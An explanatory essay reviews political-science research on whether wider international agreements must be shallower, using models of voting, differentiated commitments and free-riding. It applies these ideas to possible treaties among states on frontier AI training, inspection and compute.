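# The trade-off between breadth and depth in multilateral agreements, applied to AI

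## What breadth and depth mean in an agreement between states

In international relations, the trade-off between breadth and depth is the claim that the more states join an agreement, the less it can require of each. A treaty needs the consent of every state that signs it, so reluctant states tend to weaken the terms towards what they will accept. Scholars developed the idea for agreements on tariffs, pollution and weapons. For AI, the question is whether the United States, China and a few others would actually agree to stronger limits among themselves than nearly every state in the world would agree to together.

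The political scientist Michael Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, describes the trade-off as the claim that adding a particular state to an agreement lowers the other members' level of cooperation, and he disputes that this holds in general. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), whose work helped make the idea prominent, were themselves unsure of it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, they suggested that small memberships might explain why some regimes are deep, but wrote "We do not know" in answer to whether the trade-off was real.

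Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Breadth is the number of states that are party to an agreement. It is best judged relative to the number of states that matter to the problem. Gilligan points out that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea has no reason to include states that do not border it. Coverage is the share of the regulated activity that the parties account for, such as their share of world trade or emissions. In an AI agreement, the activity might be training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

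### Depth as a departure from what states would have done

Downs and colleagues would ideally measure a treaty's depth by the extent to which it captures the benefits of perfect cooperation in its field. Since nobody can say what the perfect treaty would look like, they instead use how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a government's promise to cut its pollution by 30% has no depth if it was going to make that cut anyway.

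This definition rests on a counterfactual, which its authors admit they can estimate only crudely. The baseline can be the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the trend from earlier years. For AI, the two give very different answers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. Suppose a treaty froze training runs at their present size. The freeze would have no depth measured against the day of signing, because nobody would have to reduce anything. Measured against the trend, after two years it would hold developers to about a seventeenth of the computing power they would otherwise have used. The trend is the better baseline for an activity that grows this fast, though it assumes that the growth would have continued.

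Sometimes there is no counterfactual to measure depth against. The START agreement between Washington and Moscow looks deep because it cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40%, but Downs and colleagues note that the Soviet baseline is the behaviour of a political system that had ceased to exist. They liken using it to judging NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

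### Why a good record of compliance proves little

The 1996 article challenged an optimistic finding by a group of scholars it calls the managerial school. These scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed violations to vague texts, weak administrations and changes nobody could control, and concluded that better management would improve cooperation more than threats would.

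Downs and colleagues answer with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75% fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't considered that orchestras with little rehearsal time will choose easier music, such as Haydn rather than Mahler. Governments choose treaties similarly, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

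In a simple model, two states begin with tariffs of 100% and consider a treaty under which both cut them by the same proportion. Each would gain from the treaty, but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. The only deterrent is a period of punishment in which both return to high tariffs. In one example, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and should not be applied to real negotiations. The more general result is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, so a world with little enforcement and excellent compliance may be a world of shallow treaties.

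The model assumes that each state does best by cheating while the others comply. Where states mainly need to settle on the same standard, as with a signalling code, they have no reason to cheat, and good compliance is a sign of real cooperation. The paper concedes that its argument "fizzles" if most regulatory problems are of that kind, and accepts that some deep agreements have worked with little enforcement. It does establish that the compliance rate alone cannot show whether a treaty changed a great deal or nothing.

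Downs and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement among states around that sea to control pollution. Other scholars had praised it as a case of experts bringing governments together. According to Downs and colleagues, the plan reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and it had no mechanism to enforce the minimal targets that remained. Pollution then increased. The example shows how negotiators can get every state to sign by removing the restrictions the agreement was meant to impose. It is better as an illustration than as a test, because the account is a single paragraph and its evidence for the state of the sea is a 1995 magazine article. It also does not show that a smaller group around the same sea would have agreed to more.

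### What counts as depth

So far "depth" has meant depth on paper, which is what the text of a treaty requires. Depth in behaviour is how much states actually change what they do. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) warn in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the two may differ greatly, especially where enforcement is weak.

One reason is cheating. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever drawn up and also the one with the most compliance problems; one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Another is substitution, which governments can do without breaking the rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, governments lowered tariffs as promised. As Bearce and colleagues describe it, some then protected their industries with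 other barriers and with undervalued currencies, which the rules did not prohibit. Similarly, if an AI treaty restricted only the size of training runs, developers could comply in full and use the spare computing power to improve their models in other ways.

The range of issues an agreement covers is separate from its breadth, which Bearce and colleagues measure by counting members. They would place range closer to depth, at least for trade, where extending a treaty from manufactured goods to services binds governments further. For AI, it seems safer to separate range from depth too. A declaration can mention jobs, bias, weapons and the environment without requiring anything on them, while an agreement on a single subject, such as the location of large stocks of chips, could be very deep.

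Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, also object to treating depth as one quantity. They distinguish the precision of the duties, monitoring and enforcement, procedures for settling disputes, assistance to members and a secretariat, and examine all of these statistically across environmental treaties. They illustrate differences in precision with two climate agreements. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change mainly obliged states to report and undergo review, whereas the Kyoto Protocol gave a specific group of countries numerical targets and a deadline for meeting them.

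Whether assistance belongs on the list is debatable. Money for poorer members may change what they do, which would make it depth in the 1996 sense, or it may pay them for what they had already planned. Precise duties, monitoring and enforcement matter most for AI, and a treaty can be strong in one and weak in another. The GATT had precise rules on tariffs, but its enforcement was weak because a panel's report could be adopted only by consensus, so a government that lost a case could block it. An AI treaty could instead give inspectors free access to every data centre but set no rules on what may happen inside.

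### Six steps of obligation on AI

Comparing agreements on AI requires a rough scale of depth. The scale below ranks obligations from lightest to heaviest by what a state would have to give up. The order is a working judgement and does not come from any treaty.

1. Joint statements. A state signs a declaration of principles and gives up little more than the freedom to contradict it without embarrassment.
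2. Reporting. A government tells the other parties what its developers are building and what has gone wrong, which costs it some secrecy, although it still decides what goes into the report.
3. Testing before release. Developers must put a frontier model through agreed tests before the public can use it, so the state gives up some control over timing and, if outsiders run the tests, some privacy about what the model can do.
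4. Resident evaluators and audits. Outside experts work inside the companies and check their records, and the state loses the ability to keep unreleased models and methods to itself.
5. Inspection of data centres and accounting for chips. Inspectors visit the sites and the state declares where its AI chips are, which exposes the size and location of computing power that its armed forces may also want to use.
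6. Limits on training, or a halt. The state gives up models that it could have built, along with whatever commercial or military lead they would have brought.

An obligation is intrusive if it lets outsiders inspect, test or limit a state's AI work. Joint statements and reporting are not intrusive. Testing before release is intrusive if someone other than the state's own agencies does it, and the obligations further down the list are always intrusive.

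Governments will rank these burdens differently. One that worries mainly about industrial espionage might find an inspector who counts chips easier to accept than an evaluator who sits among its researchers. The heavier steps also do not automatically include the lighter ones. A promise to halt training, with no inspection behind it, is very deep on paper but could have almost no effect on behaviour, since the other parties would have no good way to tell whether anyone had stopped. The depth of every step also depends on what a country would have done without the agreement. A duty to test all models before release changes very little in a country whose developers already do so, but it might transform practice somewhere else.

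### Why a few states can cover most of the activity

Breadth and coverage are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but they can rise at different rates. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with twenty-nine states and the European Community. These were a small share of the world's governments, but Gilligan reports that they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals concerned. The GATT began with twenty-three members, which made up about 60% of the market economies of the time and accounted for a much larger share of world trade.

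AI is even more lopsided. The most useful current figures are for computing power, which developers need in enormous quantities and which can be traced through customs records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the industry, estimated in its October 2026 data in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An agreement between those two states would have the smallest possible breadth but cover roughly 82% of this computing power, while an agreement among all the other states would cover about 18%.

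The concentration seems to be increasing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, gives the American share of computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 as 78%. It adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but a much lower share of computing power because many of them are weaker models. China's figure is also less certain than the American one. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power, but the range was so wide (the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips) that the central estimate is very uncertain.

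Computing power is only an indirect measure of frontier development. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the leading developers account for less than half of all AI computing power, so a country's share of chips is not the same as its share of frontier training. But more direct evidence points the same way. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, attributes nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models to the United States and China. The database is selective, and Poleg divides models with developers in several countries equally among those countries, but neither problem looks large enough to bring a third state near the top.

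Coverage also depends on what an agreement regulates. A rule about training would cover most of the world's AI training if only the United States and China joined. A rule about chip manufacturing would also need Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The coverage of inspections depends on how many sites inspectors can enter. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*, reports that the sixty or so largest AI data centres, including those still under construction, amount to about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. If the United States and China signed a treaty that opened only those sites to inspectors, most of the world's AI chips would remain uninspected.

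## Why one rule for all weakens as members join, and when it need not

Whether extra members weaken an agreement depends a good deal on whether they must all do the same thing. A common rule sets one policy level for every member, and admitting reluctant states tends to make that level laxer. An agreement can also set different levels of obligation for different members. A reluctant state can then promise less without others having to do the same, and the trade-off between breadth and depth may disappear.

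### Voting on a single level

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom worked out the argument for a common rule in a 1998 article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Gilligan retells it with eleven states that pump waste into the same body of water. Each state prefers a different common limit on pollution, and they are numbered in order from state 1, which wants the strictest limit, to state 11, which wants the laxest.

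Suppose that all eleven states are members and decide by simple majority. They will choose the limit state 6 prefers, because states 6 to 11 have enough votes to defeat anything stricter and states 1 to 6 have enough to defeat anything laxer. If only the five most willing states had founded the agreement, they would have chosen the limit state 3 prefers. Suppose, for illustration, that state 1 prefers a limit of 10 units, state 2 a limit of 20, and so on up to 110. Eleven members would choose 60, and the five most willing would choose 30.

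The 1998 article used a two-thirds majority, which makes a range of limits stable. Let n be the number of members and z the share of votes needed to change the rule. A proposal needs U votes, where U is zn rounded up to a whole number. L is n − U + 1. No coalition can overturn a limit between the preferences of state L and state U.

With 31 members and a two-thirds rule, zn is about 20.7, so U is 21 and L is 11. If the limit is at the 21st state's preference, only the 20 states before it in the line want a stricter limit, one vote too few to change it. If the limit is at the 11th state's preference, only the 20 states after it want a laxer one, which is again one vote too few. Every level in between is safe for the same reason.

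The final limit within that range depends on where the talks began and who proposed what. States that start from a lax limit and tighten it in small steps will stop at the limit state U prefers, because another step would fall one vote short. Among the eleven states around the water, state U is state 8 and the limit is 80. Among the five most willing, it is state 4 and the limit is 40. The higher voting threshold makes both agreements laxer, but the smaller group's is still stricter.

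A strict limit on a few states can leave the water dirtier than a looser limit on all of them. Gilligan notes that excluding states gets more from the willing but gives up whatever the others would have done. In the invented example, suppose that without a treaty each state would pollute at the level it prefers for the limit, for a total of 660 units. Under simple majority voting, a limit of 60 for all eleven states lowers the total to 510. A limit of 30 for the five most willing lowers it only to 630, because those states would pollute little even without a treaty.

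The average cut is smaller in the small agreement, at 6 units per member against nearly 14 in the large one. The trade-off still holds for particular members. State 5 has to cut from 50 to 30 in the small group but doesn't have to cut at all in the large one. These figures probably understate what small groups can do, because a government may want a common limit much stricter than the level it would choose alone, as long as others have to meet it too.

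### When every state has a veto

Majority voting is an odd model for a treaty. Gilligan points out that a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law, while a state that loses can refuse to sign. Under unanimity, U equals n and L equals 1 in the formula, so nobody can overturn a limit that lies between the strictest and the laxest preference. If the members have no limit yet, the most reluctant state has the advantage, because it can refuse and continue as before.

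The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. He argued that where an agreement needs the consent of all the significant parties, they will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), accept that the logic holds in many negotiations but think it applies less widely than scholars often suppose. Underdal later limited the veto to states that the agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, entered into force even though the United States had rejected it.

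States usually decide by consent. In counts that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce from a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules states use in practice. States evidently leave formal voting rules unused quite often, perhaps because outvoting a state is of little use if it can then leave.

A reluctant state may also give way. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity, and Britain was the least willing member. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions. But talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity because the group of reluctant countries was large enough to hold out. The members reached an ambitious agreement once the decision rule changed to majority voting.

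Underdal's argument assumes that each state goes its own way if the parties fail to agree, which is reasonable when no agreement exists. But in an established organisation the existing rule usually stays in force, so a veto also protects strict rules from states that want to relax them. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could in principle have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, no single member could lift them. In the 1990s Britain and several other governments wanted to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice, but the unanimity requirement stopped them.

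Under unanimity, the order of votes can affect how ambitious the outcome is. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two states that both prefer either of two reforms to the existing rule, but one favors the ambitious reform and the other the modest one. If the ambitious reform comes up first, the less ambitious state vetoes it, knowing that its partner will still accept the modest one. If the modest reform comes up first, the more ambitious state can veto it and wait for the ambitious one. Unanimity therefore does not guarantee a weak outcome. Because it makes change difficult, it hinders ambition when states are creating a new obligation, but it may later protect that obligation from being weakened.

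### Large numbers and diverse preferences

Other explanations of the trade-off don't assume that anybody votes. The simplest is that bargaining takes more work as the number of parties grows. If every pair of states had to settle terms separately, five states would need ten bargains, the twenty-three founding members of the GATT would have needed 253, and 190 states would need almost 18,000. Multilateral talks exist partly to avoid this, but each party still has to find out what the others will accept. Falkner (2015), reviewing proposals for small "climate clubs", lists more effective bargaining among the main powers as one of their main potential benefits, though he is sceptical about how much such clubs can achieve.

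Scholars often trace the discussion of how the number of states affects cooperation to Miles Kahler's *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992). Kahler describes the institutions that the United States promoted after 1945 as open to nearly everyone. Joining placed some demands on states, but these were light enough for poor and weak countries to meet. His cases include the long conference on the law of the sea, the trade rounds and the ozone negotiations, where many governments with different interests had to agree on one text. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) counts him among the scholars who think multilateralism generally works only in small groups of states that cooperate intensively. *New Multilateralism* (2021) cites his article for the term "minilateral", which now describes deals among a few states.

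The number of members and their diversity are separate problems, however. Hovi and Sprinz summarise the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of "veto players", those whose consent a change requires. Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of changes that everyone would accept or leaves it the same, and the set shrinks as the players' preferences move further apart. On a single scale of strictness, a newcomer whose preference lies between those of two existing members doesn't shrink the set, because any change that suits both of them will suit the newcomer too. Twenty similar states could therefore find it easier to agree on a strict rule than three very different ones, even if their talks took longer.

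### A leading state that asks for equal effort

Stone and colleagues derive the trade-off from a model in which states produce something that benefits all of them, such as a stable climate or effective sanctions. A leading state chooses a group of contributors and a single level of effort required of every member. If a member fails to contribute, cooperation stops for a fixed number of periods and then resumes.

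Members that contribute the same share of their income don't add equally to the common good. Suppose the leader asks each member for 1% of its national income. A large economy's 1% adds far more than a small one's. A small state that stops paying therefore saves its whole contribution while the good it enjoys hardly shrinks in that first period, whereas a large state would notice the loss at once. As the leader demands more effort, the cost to each member rises faster than the extra benefit, so the smallest states drop out first and the minimum size of a willing member rises. These states are reluctant because they are small, even if they care about the problem as much as anyone.

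Adding members does not always weaken the rule, as the paper's own example shows. It compares three imaginary worlds, each with a leader of size 0.86 and five other states whose sizes add up to about 2. In a world with two very small states (sizes 0.02 and 0.07), the leader can ask for an effort of 13.89 if all five join and 14.47 if it keeps only the two largest, so the smaller group goes deeper. In a world where the smallest state has a size of 0.12, the leader can ask for 14.88 from all five but only 10.45 from the two largest. A bigger group produces more, so each member has more to lose if cooperation stops, and in that world this effect outweighs the difficulty of keeping the smallest state in. In the remaining world, adding members sometimes raises the demand and sometimes lowers it.

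A trade-off between breadth and depth can exist and still be a poor reason to exclude anyone. In the world where smaller groups always go deeper, the leader still does best by including all five, with a payoff of 7.96 against 5.17 for the group of two. The smaller group gains only a little depth and loses substantial contributions from those left out.

Stone and colleagues then drew thousands of random worlds and solved the model for each. On average, a larger leader asked for more effort and ended up with a smaller group. In worlds with many small states, the average demand rose from 1.80 to 2.86 as the leader grew, while the combined size of the other contributors fell from 0.88 to 0.64, out of a possible 2.

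### Letting each state promise something different

All these results come from asking every member for the same level or the same effort. Gilligan objects that many treaties don't do this. He imagines two states that care about a shared sea and one that does not. If the two can agree on low limits for themselves, he argues, admitting the third need not make them pollute more. The third state wants to keep its own pollution high but doesn't want its neighbours to pollute, so it would be happy with an agreement in which they cut a lot and it cuts a little.

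He turns this into a model with separate commitments. Each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself, z, and would like every other state to pollute nothing. If x is the level a state actually sets, its utility is

utility of state i = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (the sum of xⱼ² over all the other states j)

The best possible score is zero, for a state that pollutes as much as it likes while no other state pollutes at all. Because of the squares, a state loses very little from a first small cut and more from later ones, and its neighbours gain more from a cut by a heavy polluter than from an equal cut by a light one. If a state that prefers a level of 1 goes down to 0.9, it loses 0.01 and every other state gains 0.19. Without a treaty no state makes this cut, because only the others would gain from it, but all of them gain if they cut together.

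In each round of bargaining, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the states it invites and sets a pollution level for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, there is no treaty in that round, all the states pollute as they like, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is in force, its members punish any cheating by returning to their own preferred pollution levels for a fixed number of periods.

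A successful proposal must meet two conditions. The first, which Gilligan calls the participation constraint, is that each state must get at least as much from accepting as it expects from refusing and waiting for another round. The second, the compliance constraint, is that each member must do at least as well by keeping its promise as by cheating and being punished. The proposer has no reason to offer any state more than these conditions require, so states that suffer badly without a treaty will accept heavy duties, while those that are fairly comfortable without one can hold out for light duties.

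The proposer therefore wants every state to join. Inviting another state cannot hurt the proposer, because it can always let that state keep its preferred level. If the newcomer makes even a small cut, all the other members are better off than they need to be to sign, so the proposer can ask them for further cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, which lets the proposer ask for more, until further cuts become too painful to be worth demanding. The proposer usually keeps some of the gain by relaxing its own limit. Gilligan proves that, apart from the proposer's, no existing member's limit gets laxer when another state joins.

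### The numbers in Gilligan's example

In the simplest case, five states all prefer a level of 1. The proposer ends up at 0.486 and the other four at 0.25, and this gap is the advantage of making the offer.

Gilligan then makes one state reluctant by raising its preferred level to 2. He compares a treaty among all five states with a treaty among only the four willing ones. One of those four proposes the treaty in both cases.

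| | No treaty | All five join | Reluctant state left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's level | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Level of each of the other three willing states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| Reluctant state's level | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |
| Proposer's utility | −7 | −2.06 | −4.62 |
| Reluctant state's utility | −4 | −0.739 | −0.549 |

There is no trade-off here, because leaving out the reluctant state makes the other four cut less in total. The proposer cuts slightly more in the smaller treaty, but the other three willing states cut much less, so the four states' combined pollution rises from about 0.84 to 1.465. The reluctant state goes back to polluting at 2.

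In this example, the reluctant state, which is the largest polluter, cuts by about a third, while three of the willing states cut by 89%. Those three accept because their utility would otherwise be −7, and under the treaty it is −2.87. The treaty removes the trade-off between breadth and depth, but the states that care most carry most of the burden. The utility function does not account for resentment, and a finance minister in one of those states might struggle to defend such a deal at home.

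Gilligan does not work through the same example under a common rule, but the result is easy to calculate from his utility function. If the reluctant state prefers 2.2 instead of 2, and will join as long as it does no worse than with no treaty, it will accept any common limit between 0.28 and 0.60. The four willing states would choose 0.25 on their own, so they must accept a laxer limit to admit the reluctant state.

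They should still admit the reluctant state, even though it is the largest polluter. Their utility is about −0.83 with all five at 0.28, compared with −5.59 if they leave it outside and hold themselves to 0.25. The reluctant state rejects every common limit only when its preferred level rises above about 2.24. Separate commitments still work above that level. If it prefers 2.5, for instance, it could cut to 2.2 while the others cut to 0.8, and all five would be better off than before.

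### What keeps the reluctant state in

The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness in the argument. The reluctant state scores −0.739 inside the treaty and −0.549 outside it, so it would rather let the others cut pollution without it. In the model it signs because one refusal blocks the treaty for everyone, and it would then face the other four states' full pollution until the next round.

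Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Real treaties rarely need every relevant state to ratify before they take effect, though most require a substantial number. The threat to have no treaty unless the reluctant state signs is also hard to believe. If that state announced that it would never sign, the proposer would face −7 with no treaty or −4.62 with a treaty of four, and would presumably choose the treaty. Gilligan has therefore shown that a reluctant member need not dilute what the others promise, but not that it will join. The incentive to stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint is a separate obstacle to broad agreements.

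The model also assumes that every state knows every other state's preferred level, which is why the proposer can offer each one exactly enough and the bargaining ends in the first round. Separate commitments reward a state for seeming reluctant, so it has a reason to exaggerate its preferred level if it can. In the example with five identical states, an honest state that isn't the proposer has to cut from 1 to 0.25. If it could persuade the others that it prefers 2, they would give it a limit of 1.34, and it could comply without cutting. This would be very hard where its neighbours can measure what it already emits, but it might be possible where the activity is secret. A common rule is less tailored to each state and leaves less room for this kind of bluffing.

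The model also assumes that members can see cheating. They punish a violation in the following period by polluting more, which also harms the other members because pollution can't be directed at one state. If violations were hard to detect, the compliance constraint would be tighter and the cuts in the table might not be sustainable. A treaty with many members would also have more places to monitor.

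With Gilligan's utility function, a state outside the treaty pollutes at the same level whatever the members do, an assumption that matters for activities that can move. He notes that with other functions, states might pollute more when others pollute less. An agreement that left out a large state would then do even worse than his example suggests, and states outside it would have even more reason to stay out.

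### Must the obligation be the same for everyone?

In their reply to Gilligan, Stone and colleagues agree that a leader who could set a different quota for each country would get universal participation. They set that case aside as unrealistic, since actual agreements do not attract everyone. In their view, treaties nearly always follow general rules, such as equal percentage cuts in tariffs or contributions in line with economic size. General rules seem fair and save the parties from haggling over each country's share. They think the trade-off can appear even when the rule is not strictly equal, as long as the leader has limited freedom to adjust it for individual countries.

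Gilligan treats the Kyoto Protocol as a plain case of separate commitments, because each country with a target received its own. Stone and colleagues reply that negotiators reached those targets by arguing about general rules, such as special base years for formerly communist countries and credits for countries with large forests, and that the bargaining was inefficient. Both descriptions could be right, because separate commitments were possible but hard to negotiate.

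Gilligan's historical evidence is suggestive but thin. The GATT's founders invited states widely, and India, one of the most protectionist countries, was an early member. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, about 89% of the world's market economies. If the founders of these institutions had feared that wide membership would dilute the agreements, they would probably have been more selective. But members of a trade agreement can withhold its benefits from outsiders, and Gilligan concedes that he has not modelled this.

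He also names cases where a single policy is unavoidable. Countries that share a currency share one money supply, and European governments argued over whether a "hard core" should go ahead with monetary union while the others waited. The European Community's common external tariff is another case. To reach the common level, some members had to raise their tariffs on American frozen chicken, which made them less open to outside trade than before, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. Shared technical standards also require a single policy, because their value comes from everyone using the same one.

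A practical way to judge a proposed obligation is to imagine giving one state a lighter version of it. If the other members would still gain from what that state does, and would have no reason to reduce their own efforts, the obligation can differ by state and a reluctant member need not weaken it. Most limits on pollution meet both conditions. If the lighter version would defeat the purpose, as a second currency would in a monetary union, the obligation has to be the same for all, and each less willing member is likely to weaken it.

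Rivalry can keep states from accepting different obligations even when there is no technical need for uniform ones. In Gilligan's model, a state always welcomes another state's cuts and never minds having cut more than its neighbour, but military competitors do mind. Two rivals could write a treaty with different ceilings on missiles, or on the size of AI training runs, but the one with the lower ceiling may refuse to sign unless it gets something else in return.

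## States that stay outside and benefit anyway

A government can want a treaty to succeed and still prefer to stay out of it. If other states cut their pollution, the air also improves for countries that did nothing. Restraint in AI could work the same way. If it lowered the risk of an accident that could harm people anywhere, states that carried on as before would be safer too. Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden, and it can keep an agreement small even when every state cares equally about the problem.

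Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates how much restraint is lost when each country decides alone. In his model, a country counts only the damage its emissions do at home, so it sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions multiplied by its share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each would charge a tenth of the efficient price. For the actual distribution of national economies, he estimates that the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one.

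### A stable group of four states out of ten

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or stay in one, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that hold together without outside enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the usual version of the model, states first decide independently whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

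An invented example with ten identical states shows how this works. A state that acts loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone ends up 2.5 worse off, so without an agreement no state acts. A group of three wouldn't act either, because each member would lose 3.5 and gain 3. In a group of four, each member ends up 0.5 better off.

| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | What a member would get by leaving |
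|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

Of the groups that act, only the group of four is stable. If one of the four left, the remaining three would stop acting, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joined, its benefit would rise from 4 to 5, but it would pay 3.5 and end up with 1.5 instead of 4. In any larger group, a member gains 2.5 by leaving, because the others keep acting. All ten states would be better off if all ten acted, but an agreement among them would lose members until four were left.

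If c is the cost of acting and b the benefit to each state, the size of the stable group is c/b, rounded up to a whole number. This size does not depend on how many states exist, so with 190 states instead of ten, four would still join, or about 2% of the total. Barrett's 1994 models similarly implied that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a problem.

The formula also implies that groups are largest when cooperation brings the smallest gains. If acting cost 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, although full cooperation would give everyone 8.5. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, notes that in such models a self-enforcing agreement can achieve full cooperation only when the result is nearly the same as with no cooperation. Full membership may therefore be as poor a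 sign of success as the good compliance record Downs and colleagues warned about.

Downs and colleagues concentrated on members that break their promises. Barrett (1998) argued that states that never join are the harder problem: "The constraint on international cooperation is free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement." The ten-state example supports him in one respect, since a state that wants to avoid the cost can legally stay out instead of cheating. But cheating may be more attractive than staying out if a treaty is hard to verify and membership brings other advantages.

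The model also does not determine which four states join. Each member would rather be one of the six outsiders, who get eight times as much, so all ten states have a reason to wait for others to join.

### When members are expected to do more as the group grows

In the ten-state example, a state either acts or does not. Barrett's 2013 article also describes the standard case, in which states choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. Members of an agreement consider how their cuts benefit one another, so each should cut more as membership grows.

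Suppose there are twenty countries, and each cuts its pollution by 1 unit if it is outside any agreement. In a group of three, each member cuts 3 units, and if all twenty cooperated, each would cut 20. Only the group of three is stable, but it raises the total cut from 20 units to 26, whereas full cooperation would reach 400. A country that left the full agreement would avoid nearly all the cost and lose little of the benefit, because it would cut 1 unit instead of 20 while the other nineteen would each still cut 19.

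Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox" and reports that studies of climate agreements almost always find that stable coalitions are either small or shallow. This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, but reluctant states diluting a common rule don't cause it here, because all twenty countries want the same thing.

Nordhaus finds that if several agreements can coexist, ten identical countries would form five pairs. The average carbon price would double, but only to a fifth of the efficient level. Countries of different sizes would also pair up, the largest with the second largest. He suggests the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example.

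For AI, a stable agreement between two states could cover much more than it would if all states were equal, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. The smaller states outside it would have little to contribute at present, although restricted work might move to them.

### Asking less of each member

An agreement can sometimes keep more members by demanding less of them. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) keeps most of the standard model but assumes that members adopt only a fixed share of the emissions cuts that would be best for the group. Smaller cuts reduce what a country saves by leaving.

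Under his method, three of the twenty countries stay in a treaty with fully ambitious targets, and each cuts 3 units. If the treaty requires 65% of what would be best for the group, five stay in and each cuts 3.25. If it requires 18%, all twenty stay in and each cuts 3.6. The world total is then 72 units, compared with 26 under fully ambitious targets, but this is less than a fifth of the 400 that full cooperation would bring.

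A country that left the twenty-member treaty would save slightly less in costs than it would lose in benefits, because the other nineteen would also relax their cuts a little. Each member cuts slightly more than the members of the three-country treaty do. The targets are modest only compared with what twenty countries would ideally do together. The broader treaty is also deeper when measured against what each country would have done alone.

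This depends on the first cuts being cheaper than later ones. In the ten-state example, half the action would cost half as much and bring half the benefit, so c/b would still be 3.5 and only four states would join, however little the agreement required. The target also has to go beyond what outsiders do anyway, and enough countries have to join to make up for each one doing less. Finus proves that moderate targets enlarge the group under fairly general conditions, but his result that they reduce total emissions covers only two particular welfare functions.

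Finus finds that when a small, ambitious agreement already exists, outsiders will join a more modest version only if total emissions fall, in which case everyone gains. If there is no agreement yet, countries might settle for a modest treaty that is worse than the ambitious one, though he thinks this is unlikely. His model assumes identical countries, and he expects, but does not prove, that the argument also holds for unequal ones.

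In a later version, *Modesty may pay!* (Finus and Maus 2008) reaches the same overall conclusion, that modest targets can bring in more countries and make the treaty more successful, but cannot achieve the best possible outcome. Barrett (2002) had made a similar argument in *Consensus Treaties*. He relaxed the usual assumption about rational behaviour and found that countries often do better with a treaty that does as much as it can while keeping everyone in.

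It is less clear why the members would leave their targets so low. In the twenty-country example, each member gets about 65.5 from cuts of 3.6 units but would get 200 if they all cut 20. They would be tempted to raise the target together, but the treaty would then start losing members. Barrett's full definition of a self-enforcing treaty requires that the members do not want to change their obligations, and the modest treaty fails that condition unless something prevents them from raising the target. A unanimity rule, which lets any member veto a higher target, might do so.

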